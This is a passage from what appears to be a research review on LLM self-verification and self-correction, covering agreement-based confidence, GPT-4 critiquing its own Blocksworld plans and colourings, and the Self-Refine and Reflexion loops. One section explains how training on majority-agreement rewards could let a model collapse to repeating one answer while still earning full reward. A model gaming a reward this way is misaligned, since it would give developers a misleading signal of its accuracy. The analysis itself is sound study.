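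The argument also fails for widespread misconceptions. If a myth appears more often in the training text than its correction, a model that reproduces the text faithfully will repeat the myth in sample after sample. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work, which does not distinguish between the truth and what people say.

Open-ended tasks cause the opposite error, in which correct answers disagree. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and tested whether low entropy, meaning close agreement among the answers, identified the questions a model could answer. On programming problems, entropy became a worse guide as models grew. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs. A system that rejected answers with low agreement would therefore reject some of these correct programs.

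Grouping answers by meaning helps when they differ only in wording, but it does not fully solve this, since two good essays can make different points. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, a 2025 paper on choosing the consensus among long answers, reports scores about as well calibrated as ordinary agreement on short-answer tasks. On long answers, they were much better calibrated than an earlier method's. The consensus response is still only the one most similar to the others, so it may be wrong.

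### When wrong answers agree

In the largest of these tests of agreement, Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from the GPT-4.1 family. They drew 50 samples per question from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement correlated positively with accuracy in all twelve settings, but only weakly to moderately, from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was stronger on AIME than on GPQA for every model. One would expect this if wrong answers coincide by chance less often among AIME's thousand possible answers than among GPQA's four.

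The GPQA results show how little a high score can mean.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Wrong when agreement was at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with written reasoning | 0.79 | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with one another more than the smaller models' answers did, but GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. A system that accepted every answer with agreement of 0.8 or more would have accepted GPT-4.1's answer on 77% of the questions, and almost half of those answers would have been wrong. Because the participants did not record which version of each model they used, Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions. Average agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and both were right 48% of the time.

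Many of these errors were stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though they wrote their own prompts. Part of the agreement also reflected an option's position in the list rather than its content. According to Althoubi, the accuracy of the majority answer in Ding's control test fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered. Asking another company's model is only a partial remedy. In an exploratory test, the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance, much as Kohli's panel of nine judges shared errors.

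Voting on such questions can do worse than taking one answer at random. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a vote over many answers will almost always pick the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. These are small models on hard questions, where the most common answer is often wrong.

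Bahuguna found that voting only where the model is confident also failed. For Qwen2.5 7B, even samples that disagreed with the most common answer gave their own answer with near certainty. The median margin was at least 20.4 on the natural-log scale, or odds of more than 700 million to one. This is probably because the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it. The probability then measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, not whether the reasoning is sound.

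### Models trained to reason

Most leading models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate but also makes their errors more alike. Althoubi isolated the effect with Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in training or size cannot explain the result.

The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n samples are wrong and n(a) of them give the wrong answer a, it is

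C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)).

In the full-stop example, the model's four wrong answers were all 3, so C is 1. If they had been 3, 3, 4 and 6, C would be 2 / 12, or about 0.17.

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. When the comparisons were limited to questions on which both modes made at least two errors, C rose in all nine that had enough questions to analyse. This check was needed because a reasoning model gets fewer questions wrong, and those that remain may be unusually deceptive, which could have made the first result misleading.

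Voting remained as useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of questions where fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both with and without reasoning. A reasoning model's majority answer is therefore more likely to be right, but when it is wrong, the samples are less likely to disagree, which makes the error harder to detect.

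*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats agreement as a measure of how strongly a reasoning model favours an answer, not as a probability that the answer is correct, and finds that it tracks correctness across 36 combinations of models and question sets. This supports still using agreement to decide which answers to check first. Using it to accept answers without checking them requires calibrating it on a labelled sample from the same model and task.

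Such a calibration may fail even for the same model if its settings change. In Althoubi's tests of Qwen3 8B, a higher probability on the final answer predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

### Agreement as a training reward

A developer who has no answer key can also train a model by using agreement among its own answers as a substitute for correctness. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. In the full-stop example, the four answers of 3 would get 1 and the single answer of 5 would get 0, so training would make the right answer rarer.

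On GSM8K, PaLM 540B's single answers were right 56.5% of the time and its majority answers 74.4%. If such training taught the model to give its majority answer on every attempt, its accuracy would rise by almost 18 points without any labels. But agreement would then be 1 on every question, including the 25.6% that the model got wrong, so the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

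Further training could make this worse, because a model that gives the same answer to every question also has perfect agreement, and so gets the same reward as a model that is always correct. Majority rewards are therefore safest when the majority is usually right to begin with and training stops before the answers lose their variety.

Other kinds of reward already narrow a model's answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked badly calibrated, and noted that reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature, which spreads out the model's probabilities, largely repaired the calibration. Ding suggests that post-training may also explain why GPT-4.1 repeats itself so much, but did not test this. A reward for agreement would narrow the answers more directly, because it rewards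 repetition itself.

Testing the model during training on a small set of questions with known answers would reveal the problem, because agreement among its answers would rise while accuracy stayed flat.

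## GPT-4 on plans and puzzles with an exact checker

For some tasks, a short program can serve as a sound checker. Researchers can then compare a model's judgement of its own work with the program's, and can control how much detail the feedback contains. Two studies at Arizona State University did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) used a planning task called Blocksworld. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used Blocksworld and three other tasks. GPT-4's scores are now dated, but the design is still useful because it tests the source of the feedback separately from its level of detail.

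### The tasks and the loop

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. The model gets a starting arrangement and a goal, and writes a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold before it can happen. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A program called VAL checks the plan action by action and accepts it only if every precondition holds and the plan reaches the goal.

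Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names replaced by unrelated words. For example, the action "succumb" requires "pain". In graph colouring, the model must give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two points joined by an edge share a colour. A program checks every edge. The fourth task is the Game of 24, where an algebra program evaluates the model's expression.

The loop stops when the checker accepts an answer, or after 15 rounds. Before each new attempt, GPT-4 receives all its earlier attempts and the feedback on each. The checker is either GPT-4, in a separate query, or the exact program. The exact program gives feedback at one of three levels: a bare verdict, the first error, or every error. In the Game of 24, the only thing to report about a wrong answer beyond the verdict is the value of its expression, so there is no third level.

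Valmeekam and colleagues obtained these results in Blocksworld.

| Checker and feedback | Right plans | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, free critique | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| VAL, main run | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |
| VAL, bare verdict | 37 of 50 (74%) | 5.38 |
| VAL, first error | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.18 |
| VAL, all errors | 43 of 50 (86%) | 4.42 |

Stechly and colleagues also tested independent resampling, in which the exact program picks out any right answer, and self-consistency, which uses no checker. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each task.

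| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, bare verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Exact checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 resamples | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 resamples | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Self-consistency, 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

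The Blocksworld figures of 40% and 55% appear in both studies and probably come from the same runs, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Self-checking lowered the score in three of the four tasks, but only the fall in graph colouring, from 16% to 2%, is clearly too large to be due to chance. In the published version, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) claim a collapse only in "most of our domains".

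### Does detail help?

Both studies conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback hardly matters. To test this, suppose that the two kinds of feedback are equally good, and let q be the share of problems solved across both. With n problems under each kind, the standard error of the gap, or its typical size by luck alone, is

√(2q(1 − q) / n).

For Blocksworld in 2024, q is 0.735 and n is 100, so the standard error is 6.2 points. The gap between feedback that gave only a verdict and feedback that gave the first error was 27 points, or 4.3 standard errors. The same calculation for each task gives the results below.

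| Task | Bare verdict | First error | Gap in points | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2023 | 74% | 86% | +12 | 0.13 |
| Blocksworld, 2024 | 60% | 87% | +27 | Below 0.0001 |
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | +2 | 0.77 |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | −1 | 0.88 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | −2 | 0.62 |

Stechly and colleagues describe "very little difference between these three conditions", which is not true of their Blocksworld result. The 2023 gap is in the same direction, but 50 problems per condition are too few to establish it. In the Game of 24 and graph colouring, the conclusion holds in the sense that no benefit is detectable. A moderate benefit could exist, since the Game of 24 data are consistent with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 15. GPT-4 solved too few Mystery Blocksworld problems for any comparison to be informative.

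The kind of detail in the feedback may explain the difference. In a plan, every action before the first failure can be carried out, so naming the failed action shows where to start the repair. In their theory, Xu and colleagues likewise attribute most of the benefit of feedback to identifying the first wrong step. Feedback such as "This comes to 12, not 24" does not identify which operation to change. In graph colouring, a new colour for one point may clash with another neighbour. Neither study tested these explanations. Listing every error in a plan did no better than naming only the first (83% against 87%, a difference well within chance).

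To be worth using, feedback must also do better than resampling. In three of the four tasks, 15 resamples did about as well as any level of feedback, within the margin of chance. Resampling also uses less text, because its prompt stays the same length. The feedback loop sends the whole history again in every round, so its total text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

Blocksworld is again the exception. GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error in its plan, compared with 68% with 15 resamples and 72% with 25. Either gap would rarely arise by chance. When GPT-4 was told only whether its plan was correct and shown all its failed plans, it solved 60%, so the advantage came from naming the error rather than from showing past failures.

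Resampling depended on the exact checker. In Blocksworld, at least one of the 15 plans was right for 68% of problems, but the most common plan was right for only 42%. Stechly and colleagues also compared resampling with Tree of Thoughts, a search method in which a model proposes and rates partial solutions. On the same Game of 24 problems, 150 direct attempts with an exact checker solved 70%, while Tree of Thoughts had a reported 74% at about the same cost.

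### Stopping at the first acceptance

The two studies seem to disagree about how good a checker GPT-4 is. In 2023 it accepted 38 of the 45 wrong final plans in Blocksworld, a false accept rate of 84%. In 2024 it accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans that the researchers had prepared, or 19%. (A breakdown by type of plan in the same paper adds up to 49, or 14%.)

Most of this difference comes from the loop. When GPT-4 rejects a wrong plan, the loop replaces it, and when GPT-4 accepts one, the loop stops and returns it. So most of the wrong plans left at the end are ones GPT-4 accepted. If a checker accepts 18.6% of wrong plans and the model never finds a right one, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong plan within 15 independent rounds is 1 − 0.814¹⁵, or about 95%.

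The 2023 figures confirm this. GPT-4 averaged 3.48 rounds over 100 problems, so it wrote about 348 plans. At least 55 of them were right, so at most 293 were wrong, and GPT-4 accepted 38 of those. Its false accept rate over all the plans in the loop was therefore about 13%, or somewhat higher if it also rejected right plans along the way. The rate for final plans alone in the same run was 84%.

A user of such a loop needs to know how many accepted answers are right. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the false accept rate. In any round, the probability of a right answer that the checker accepts is pt, and the probability of a wrong one that it accepts is (1 − p)f. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so if these probabilities stay the same from round to round,

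share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For Blocksworld, single attempts give p = 0.40, and the prepared plans give t = 0.845 and f = 0.186. The share is therefore 0.338 / (0.338 + 0.111), or 75%. The next table applies the formula to all four tasks.

| Task | p | False accept rate | False reject rate | Share of accepted answers right, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 29% |
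| Graph colouring | 16% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 11% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 75% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 19% |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4's verdicts were right 87% of the time, but so few of its answers were right that most of those it accepted would be wrong. In graph colouring, it accepted right colourings about as rarely as wrong ones, so its acceptance was not a useful sign that a colouring was right. The loop there mostly discarded right answers and ran out of rounds on later, worse ones.

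More rounds cannot raise this share. Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that the probability of returning a right answer after N attempts is this share multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. Extra attempts bring the second factor closer to 1, so the probability approaches the share but never exceeds it. With a sound checker, f is 0, so the limit is 100%.

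In the actual Blocksworld loop, only 54 of the 92 accepted plans were right, or 59% rather than 75%. One reason is that the prepared set included 100 random plans, all of which GPT-4 rejected, but it accepted 17 of the 45 wrong plans it had generated itself. With the rates for its own plans (t = 0.96, f = 0.38), the formula gives 63%.

The other reason is that problems differ in difficulty. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance on every Blocksworld problem, 15 resamples would solve more than 99.9% of them, but they solved only 68%. In the extreme case, GPT-4 would always solve 40% of the problems and never solve the rest. With the rates from the prepared plans, almost every problem it couldn't solve would end in a false accept, and only about 41% of accepted plans would be right.

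*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming. Its checker was a set of unit tests, which some faulty programs pass. The false accept rate rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained. When a false accept carried a penalty, extra attempts soon did more harm than good.

An answer accepted after many attempts is therefore less trustworthy than one accepted early. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the probability that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − p)f / s, which is 1 minus the share above. If only one in ten of a model's answers to a problem passes (s is about 0.1) and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05), nearly half of the accepted answers could be wrong. Human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems and found that the proportion of false accepts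 rose with the number of attempts needed.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Stechly and colleagues also graded GPT-4's critiques separately from its verdicts. In Blocksworld, a critique counted as right only if it named the first action that failed and its unmet preconditions, or the goals the plan failed to achieve. These are the results for wrong plans.

| Type of wrong plan | Verdict right | Critique right |
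|---|---|---|
| Contains an impossible action | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Does not reach the goal | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Random actions | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 28 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| All | 296 of 345 (86%) | 24 of 345 (7%) |

GPT-4 rejected 25 of the 40 plans of its own that contained an impossible action, but it did not correctly explain what was wrong with any of the 40. This directly tests the claim that critiques are wrong more often than scores from the same source, and the difference is very large. The grading was strict, since a critique got no credit for naming a real failure that wasn't the first one in the plan. But GPT-4 also often made false claims, such as that a precondition failed when it held.

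When GPT-4 critiqued graph colourings, it invented edges, typically between two points of the same colour. In one example, it reported a clash between points 0 and 3, which no edge joined. It also reported one real clash, between points 9 and 11, but missed two others. Only 129 of the 500 critiques contained no invented edge or misstated colour, including just two of the 100 critiques of correct colourings.

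GPT-4's critiques of random colourings were more accurate, but these colourings contained so many real clashes that a guess was more likely to hit one. The higher accuracy therefore does not mean that GPT-4 examined them better.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 could judge an expression correctly even when it got the arithmetic wrong. When the researchers changed one operation in a correct expression, GPT-4 labelled the result wrong 92% of the time but calculated its value correctly only 48% of the time. A miscalculated value usually still differs from 24, so GPT-4 still rejects the expression. If it gave that value as feedback, the next attempt would start from a wrong number.

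Neither study ran a loop in which GPT-4 received only its own verdicts, so we cannot tell how much harm these false explanations did beyond the harm from false verdicts.

### Checking step by step

GPT-4 checked arithmetic much better when it wrote out its reasoning first. In the Game of 24, its false accept rate fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and its false reject rate from 20.7% to 4.3%. With these lower rates, the formula gives 96% as the share of accepted answers that are right, up from 29%. The self-checking loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% with the exact checker, though each check needed 17 times as much output. The change did not help in Blocksworld, which went from 55% to 53%, or in graph colouring, which went from 2% to 0%, while Mystery Blocksworld rose from 0% to 5%.

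Later models gained far more from critiquing their own plans. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a similar loop with models from October 2024 in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 49.8% to 85.5% when it checked its own plans. It reached 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques of each plan, and 91.5% with feedback from VAL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5%, and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%.

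The critic's instructions accounted for most of the difference. They included the rules of Blocksworld and directions to look up each action's preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state. Bohnet and colleagues removed these parts one after another in tests on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Instructions to the critic | First plan right | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
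| Full instructions | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Also without the procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without "verify each action" | 56.1% | 57.5% |

In the last version, the model still had to reason step by step, but not about each action, and almost all the gain disappeared. In a separate test that used the Arizona State studies' ordinary-English prompts, Gemini improved only from 18.5% to 19.2%. The failure in 2023 therefore depended on how the researchers asked for the check as well as on the model. Step-by-step checking suits Blocksworld because the task comes with a full set of rules, as few tasks outside formal planning do.

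As with GPT-4, the main remaining fault was false accepts, which accumulated over the rounds. False rejects were rare. The critic could also still mix true and false claims. In one printed example, it rightly rejected picking up a block that had another on top, but wrongly said the block was not on the table, where an earlier action had put it. None of these tests included a condition with the verdict but no critique, so they do not show how much the critiques helped beyond the verdicts.

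### Models trained to reason

Training models to reason has improved their first-attempt planning more than any form of feedback improved their plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning problems, with no tools and one attempt at each. Some problems had hundreds of blocks, while the older Blocksworld tests had at most five. VAL checked every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every name was replaced by a random string, which is a harder form of the Mystery test.

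The older tests now leave little for feedback to improve. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four tasks from the benchmark that includes Mystery Blocksworld, both alone and in a system with a conventional planner. The planner helped a weaker model, GPT-5 mini, rise from 76.6% to 91.6%. An exact checker is still useful for reasoning models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that one improved the results of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and ensured that any plan the system accepted was valid.

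Some of GPT-4's mistakes persisted in early reasoning models. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, asked six of these models to colour networks of eight points with four colours. The most common error was declaring a colourable network impossible to colour. In one set of problems, DeepSeek-R1 made this error 39 times, and in 33 of those cases its answer would have been right if the edges it invented had been real. The models invented edges while solving problems, but an invented edge would mislead a model criticising an answer in the same way. More reasoning made errors much rarer, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting made none in 2,500 attempts at the standard version of the task.

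Reasoning models can still misjudge their own plans. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) had Qwen3-14B choose among plans it had written for 24 Blocksworld problems, each with one valid plan. It chose correctly in 20 cases, but in 13 of these it had only one plan to choose from. In the other 11 problems, it found the valid plan 7 times, compared with 2 for a random pick. The model and sample are small, and the experiment tests only verdicts. Newer comparisons of bare verdicts with detailed feedback mostly use critics that know the answer, while a later experiment with the Game of 24 gives the model numerical scores without comments.

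## Self-Refine and Reflexion: critiques written without outside evidence

Most tasks have no exact checker like the one for Blocksworld, so a model revising an essay or a proof often has only its own judgement to rely on. Two methods from 2023 became standard for this kind of revision. In Self-Refine, a model judges and criticises its own answer. In Reflexion, a model takes a bare verdict or score and writes itself a lesson for the next attempt.

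### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave one model three prompts. With the first, the model answers the task. With the second, it sees the task and its answer, and writes feedback. With the third, it sees all its earlier answers with the feedback on each, and tries to write a better one. The model repeats the last two steps until it judges in its feedback that the answer is good enough, or for at most four rounds.

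Self-Refine needs no training, but each prompt contains worked examples that teach the model to write feedback that is specific (it points to the words to change) and actionable (it proposes a change). In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n one by one. It then criticized the loop as slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

These are some of the results for GPT-4.

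| Task | Measure | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Using up to 30 given words | Words covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For the preference tasks, judges compared the first answer with the revised one, and the figures give the share of comparisons that each won. A score of 74.6 against 25.4 means that judges preferred the revised answer about three times out of four. If revising added nothing of value, each version would win about half the time. Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points, which combines these preference margins with gains in accuracy.

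Accuracy on math problems barely improved because the model rarely detected its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, although it had solved only 74.8%, so it must have approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The model could make some use of its own critiques, but it couldn't reliably tell which answers needed them.

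Madaan and colleagues also varied how specific the feedback was. Specific feedback might be "avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", while generic feedback might be "improve the efficiency of the code".

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Inventing an acronym | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Reversing sentiment | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |

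The same model writes the feedback in every column, so this comparison comes close to testing detail alone. The extra detail raised the score by 12 points on sentiment reversal but by only 1.5 and 2.4 points on the other two tasks. Self-Refine also uses scores for some tasks, such as generating acronyms. A new acronym may be easier to pronounce but less relevant than the last one, so the model rates each quality with a number, and the method uses these ratings to choose among the versions.

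### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three roles. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as "success" or "failure". A language model then reads the attempt and score, and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The actor starts the task again with this reflection in its prompt. The system usually keeps the last one to three reflections.

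Reflexion therefore combines a Boolean or scalar signal with a critique, and the critique can be wrong even when the signal is right. In the Game of 24, (8 − 6) × 4 + 4 is correctly marked wrong because it equals 12. The model might then write "I multiplied too early, so I should add a 4 first", which leads to (8 − 6 + 4) × 4 = 24. But it might instead write "I should avoid subtraction", which rules out the useful first step 8 − 6.

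Reflexion did well on three kinds of task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, it completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than a baseline that also restarted failed attempts but wrote no reflections. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reached 91%, while the previous best result was GPT-4's 80%. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Given the right articles, the model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly without Reflexion and 75 with it.

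In one comparison on HotpotQA, a model gained 8 points more when it saw its last failed attempt and wrote a reflection on it than when it only saw the attempt. Both conditions used the same verdicts, so the reflection helped even though it added no outside information. The difference is about eight questions, too few to say how large the benefit usually is.

Reflexion's verdicts, however, often came from outside the model. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the reference answer and retried only the questions the model had got wrong, so a retry could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. In ALFWorld, a hand-written rule stopped attempts that repeated an action or ran past 30 steps. On the programming problems, the model wrote its own tests and ran them.

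### Removing the reference answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much such loops depend on the reference answer. Their models answered a question, wrote feedback on the answer, and then answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the reference, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

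| Model and questions | First answer | With reference answer | Without it, one round | Without it, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

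Every gain disappeared without the reference answer. Accuracy fell most on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option.

The critiques may contribute little even to the gains made with the reference answer. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If GPT-3.5 kept its right answers and made two random picks from the four remaining options on the other questions, it would reach 87.9%, close to the actual 89.7%. The same guessing would give GPT-4 91.0%, more than the 85.5% it reached with critiques.

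The totals also don't show how many answers changed in each direction. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right before the review and 183 after one round. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model corrected between 0 and 9 answers and damaged between 8 and 17, changing them from right to wrong. The damage rate was therefore 4% to 9%, while the correction rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With the reference answer, damage was impossible, so the gain of four answers means exactly four corrections.

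The wording of the prompt also mattered. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% with the first wording and to 91.0% with the second, where it stayed after another round. The drop to 91.0% is a loss of one question in 200, which is no evidence of harm.

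### Equal samples and a better first prompt

A loop that calls a model several times should be judged against other uses of the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of GSM8K problems in one attempt. With six responses, debate reached 83.2% and a majority vote reached 85.3%. With nine, debate reached 83.0% and the vote 88.2%. They did not run this test on Self-Refine, but the results show that a gain over a single attempt is weak evidence that criticism helps.

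A weak first prompt can also make revision look useful. In Self-Refine's required-words task, the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0% to 67.0% in the original test, and from 53.0% to 61.1% when Huang and colleagues repeated it. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revising them with Self-Refine lowered the score to 75.1%. Most of what the critiques had added was information that the first prompt could have included.

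### Replacing self-critique with evidence

To test whether the source of the critique mattered, Gou and colleagues also ran CRITIC, their tool-based loop, without the tools. The model's unaided critiques improved performance only slightly at best and sometimes lowered it, so most of the benefit depended on what the tools returned.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* makes a similar comparison for Reflexion, averaged over several models with about 100 questions per set.

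| Questions | First answer | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 69.5 | 88.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 67.6 | 89.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.1 | 65.0 | 81.4 |

The paper attributes the losses to weaker models that got stuck on a wrong answer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Reflexion without tools gained 4.3 points in a separate cost comparison on 150 MATH problems. Tools don't guarantee a gain either, since CRITIC lost 9 points on GSM8K in the same benchmark.

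Self-Refine, which uses no tools, improved on all six question sets where the benchmark tested it. The gains ranged from 1.1 points on CommonSenseQA to 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers rather than correcting the scientific reasoning. The models' first answers were right only 18.6% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the first prompt probably failed to get a usable answer in many cases.

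The survey by Kamoi and colleagues explains why results from 2023 and early 2024 looked contradictory. Some papers had used reference answers, and others had compared revised answers with first answers that were worse than the model could have given. Apart from these cases, self-correction succeeded when the model had reliable outside feedback, when the task was unusually easy to check, or when developers had trained the model on a large scale to correct itself.

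Self-Refine fits the survey's view that self-correction is limited by producing feedback rather than using it, because checking that a text includes every word on a list is easier than finding a flaw in a proof. This view doesn't hold in every case, since some models fail to follow even complete and correct feedback.

### The break-even accuracy

Whether revision pays depends on the starting accuracy as well as on the feedback. With p again the share of answers that are right at first, c the correction rate and d the damage rate, revision raises accuracy only if

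c / d > p / (1 − p).

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this as a rule for deciding whether to run another round. Solving it for p gives an equivalent form:

p < c / (c + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy, which is 80% if revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 57.5% after one round, while one that starts at 95% falls to 91.3%.

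If c and d stay the same, repeated rounds move accuracy toward c / (c + d). Accuracy after one round is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c, which equals p only when p = c / (c + d), and each round multiplies the distance from that limit by 1 − c − d. More rounds therefore raise accuracy if it starts below the limit and lower it if it starts above. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where the distance to the limit also shrinks by a constant factor each round.

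In practice, the rates change from round to round. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that after several rounds, models became worse at recognising right answers among those still in the loop. The easy cases leave the loop early, as they did when GPT-4 checked its own plans. Self-correction still fixed more answers than it broke in the paper's tests.

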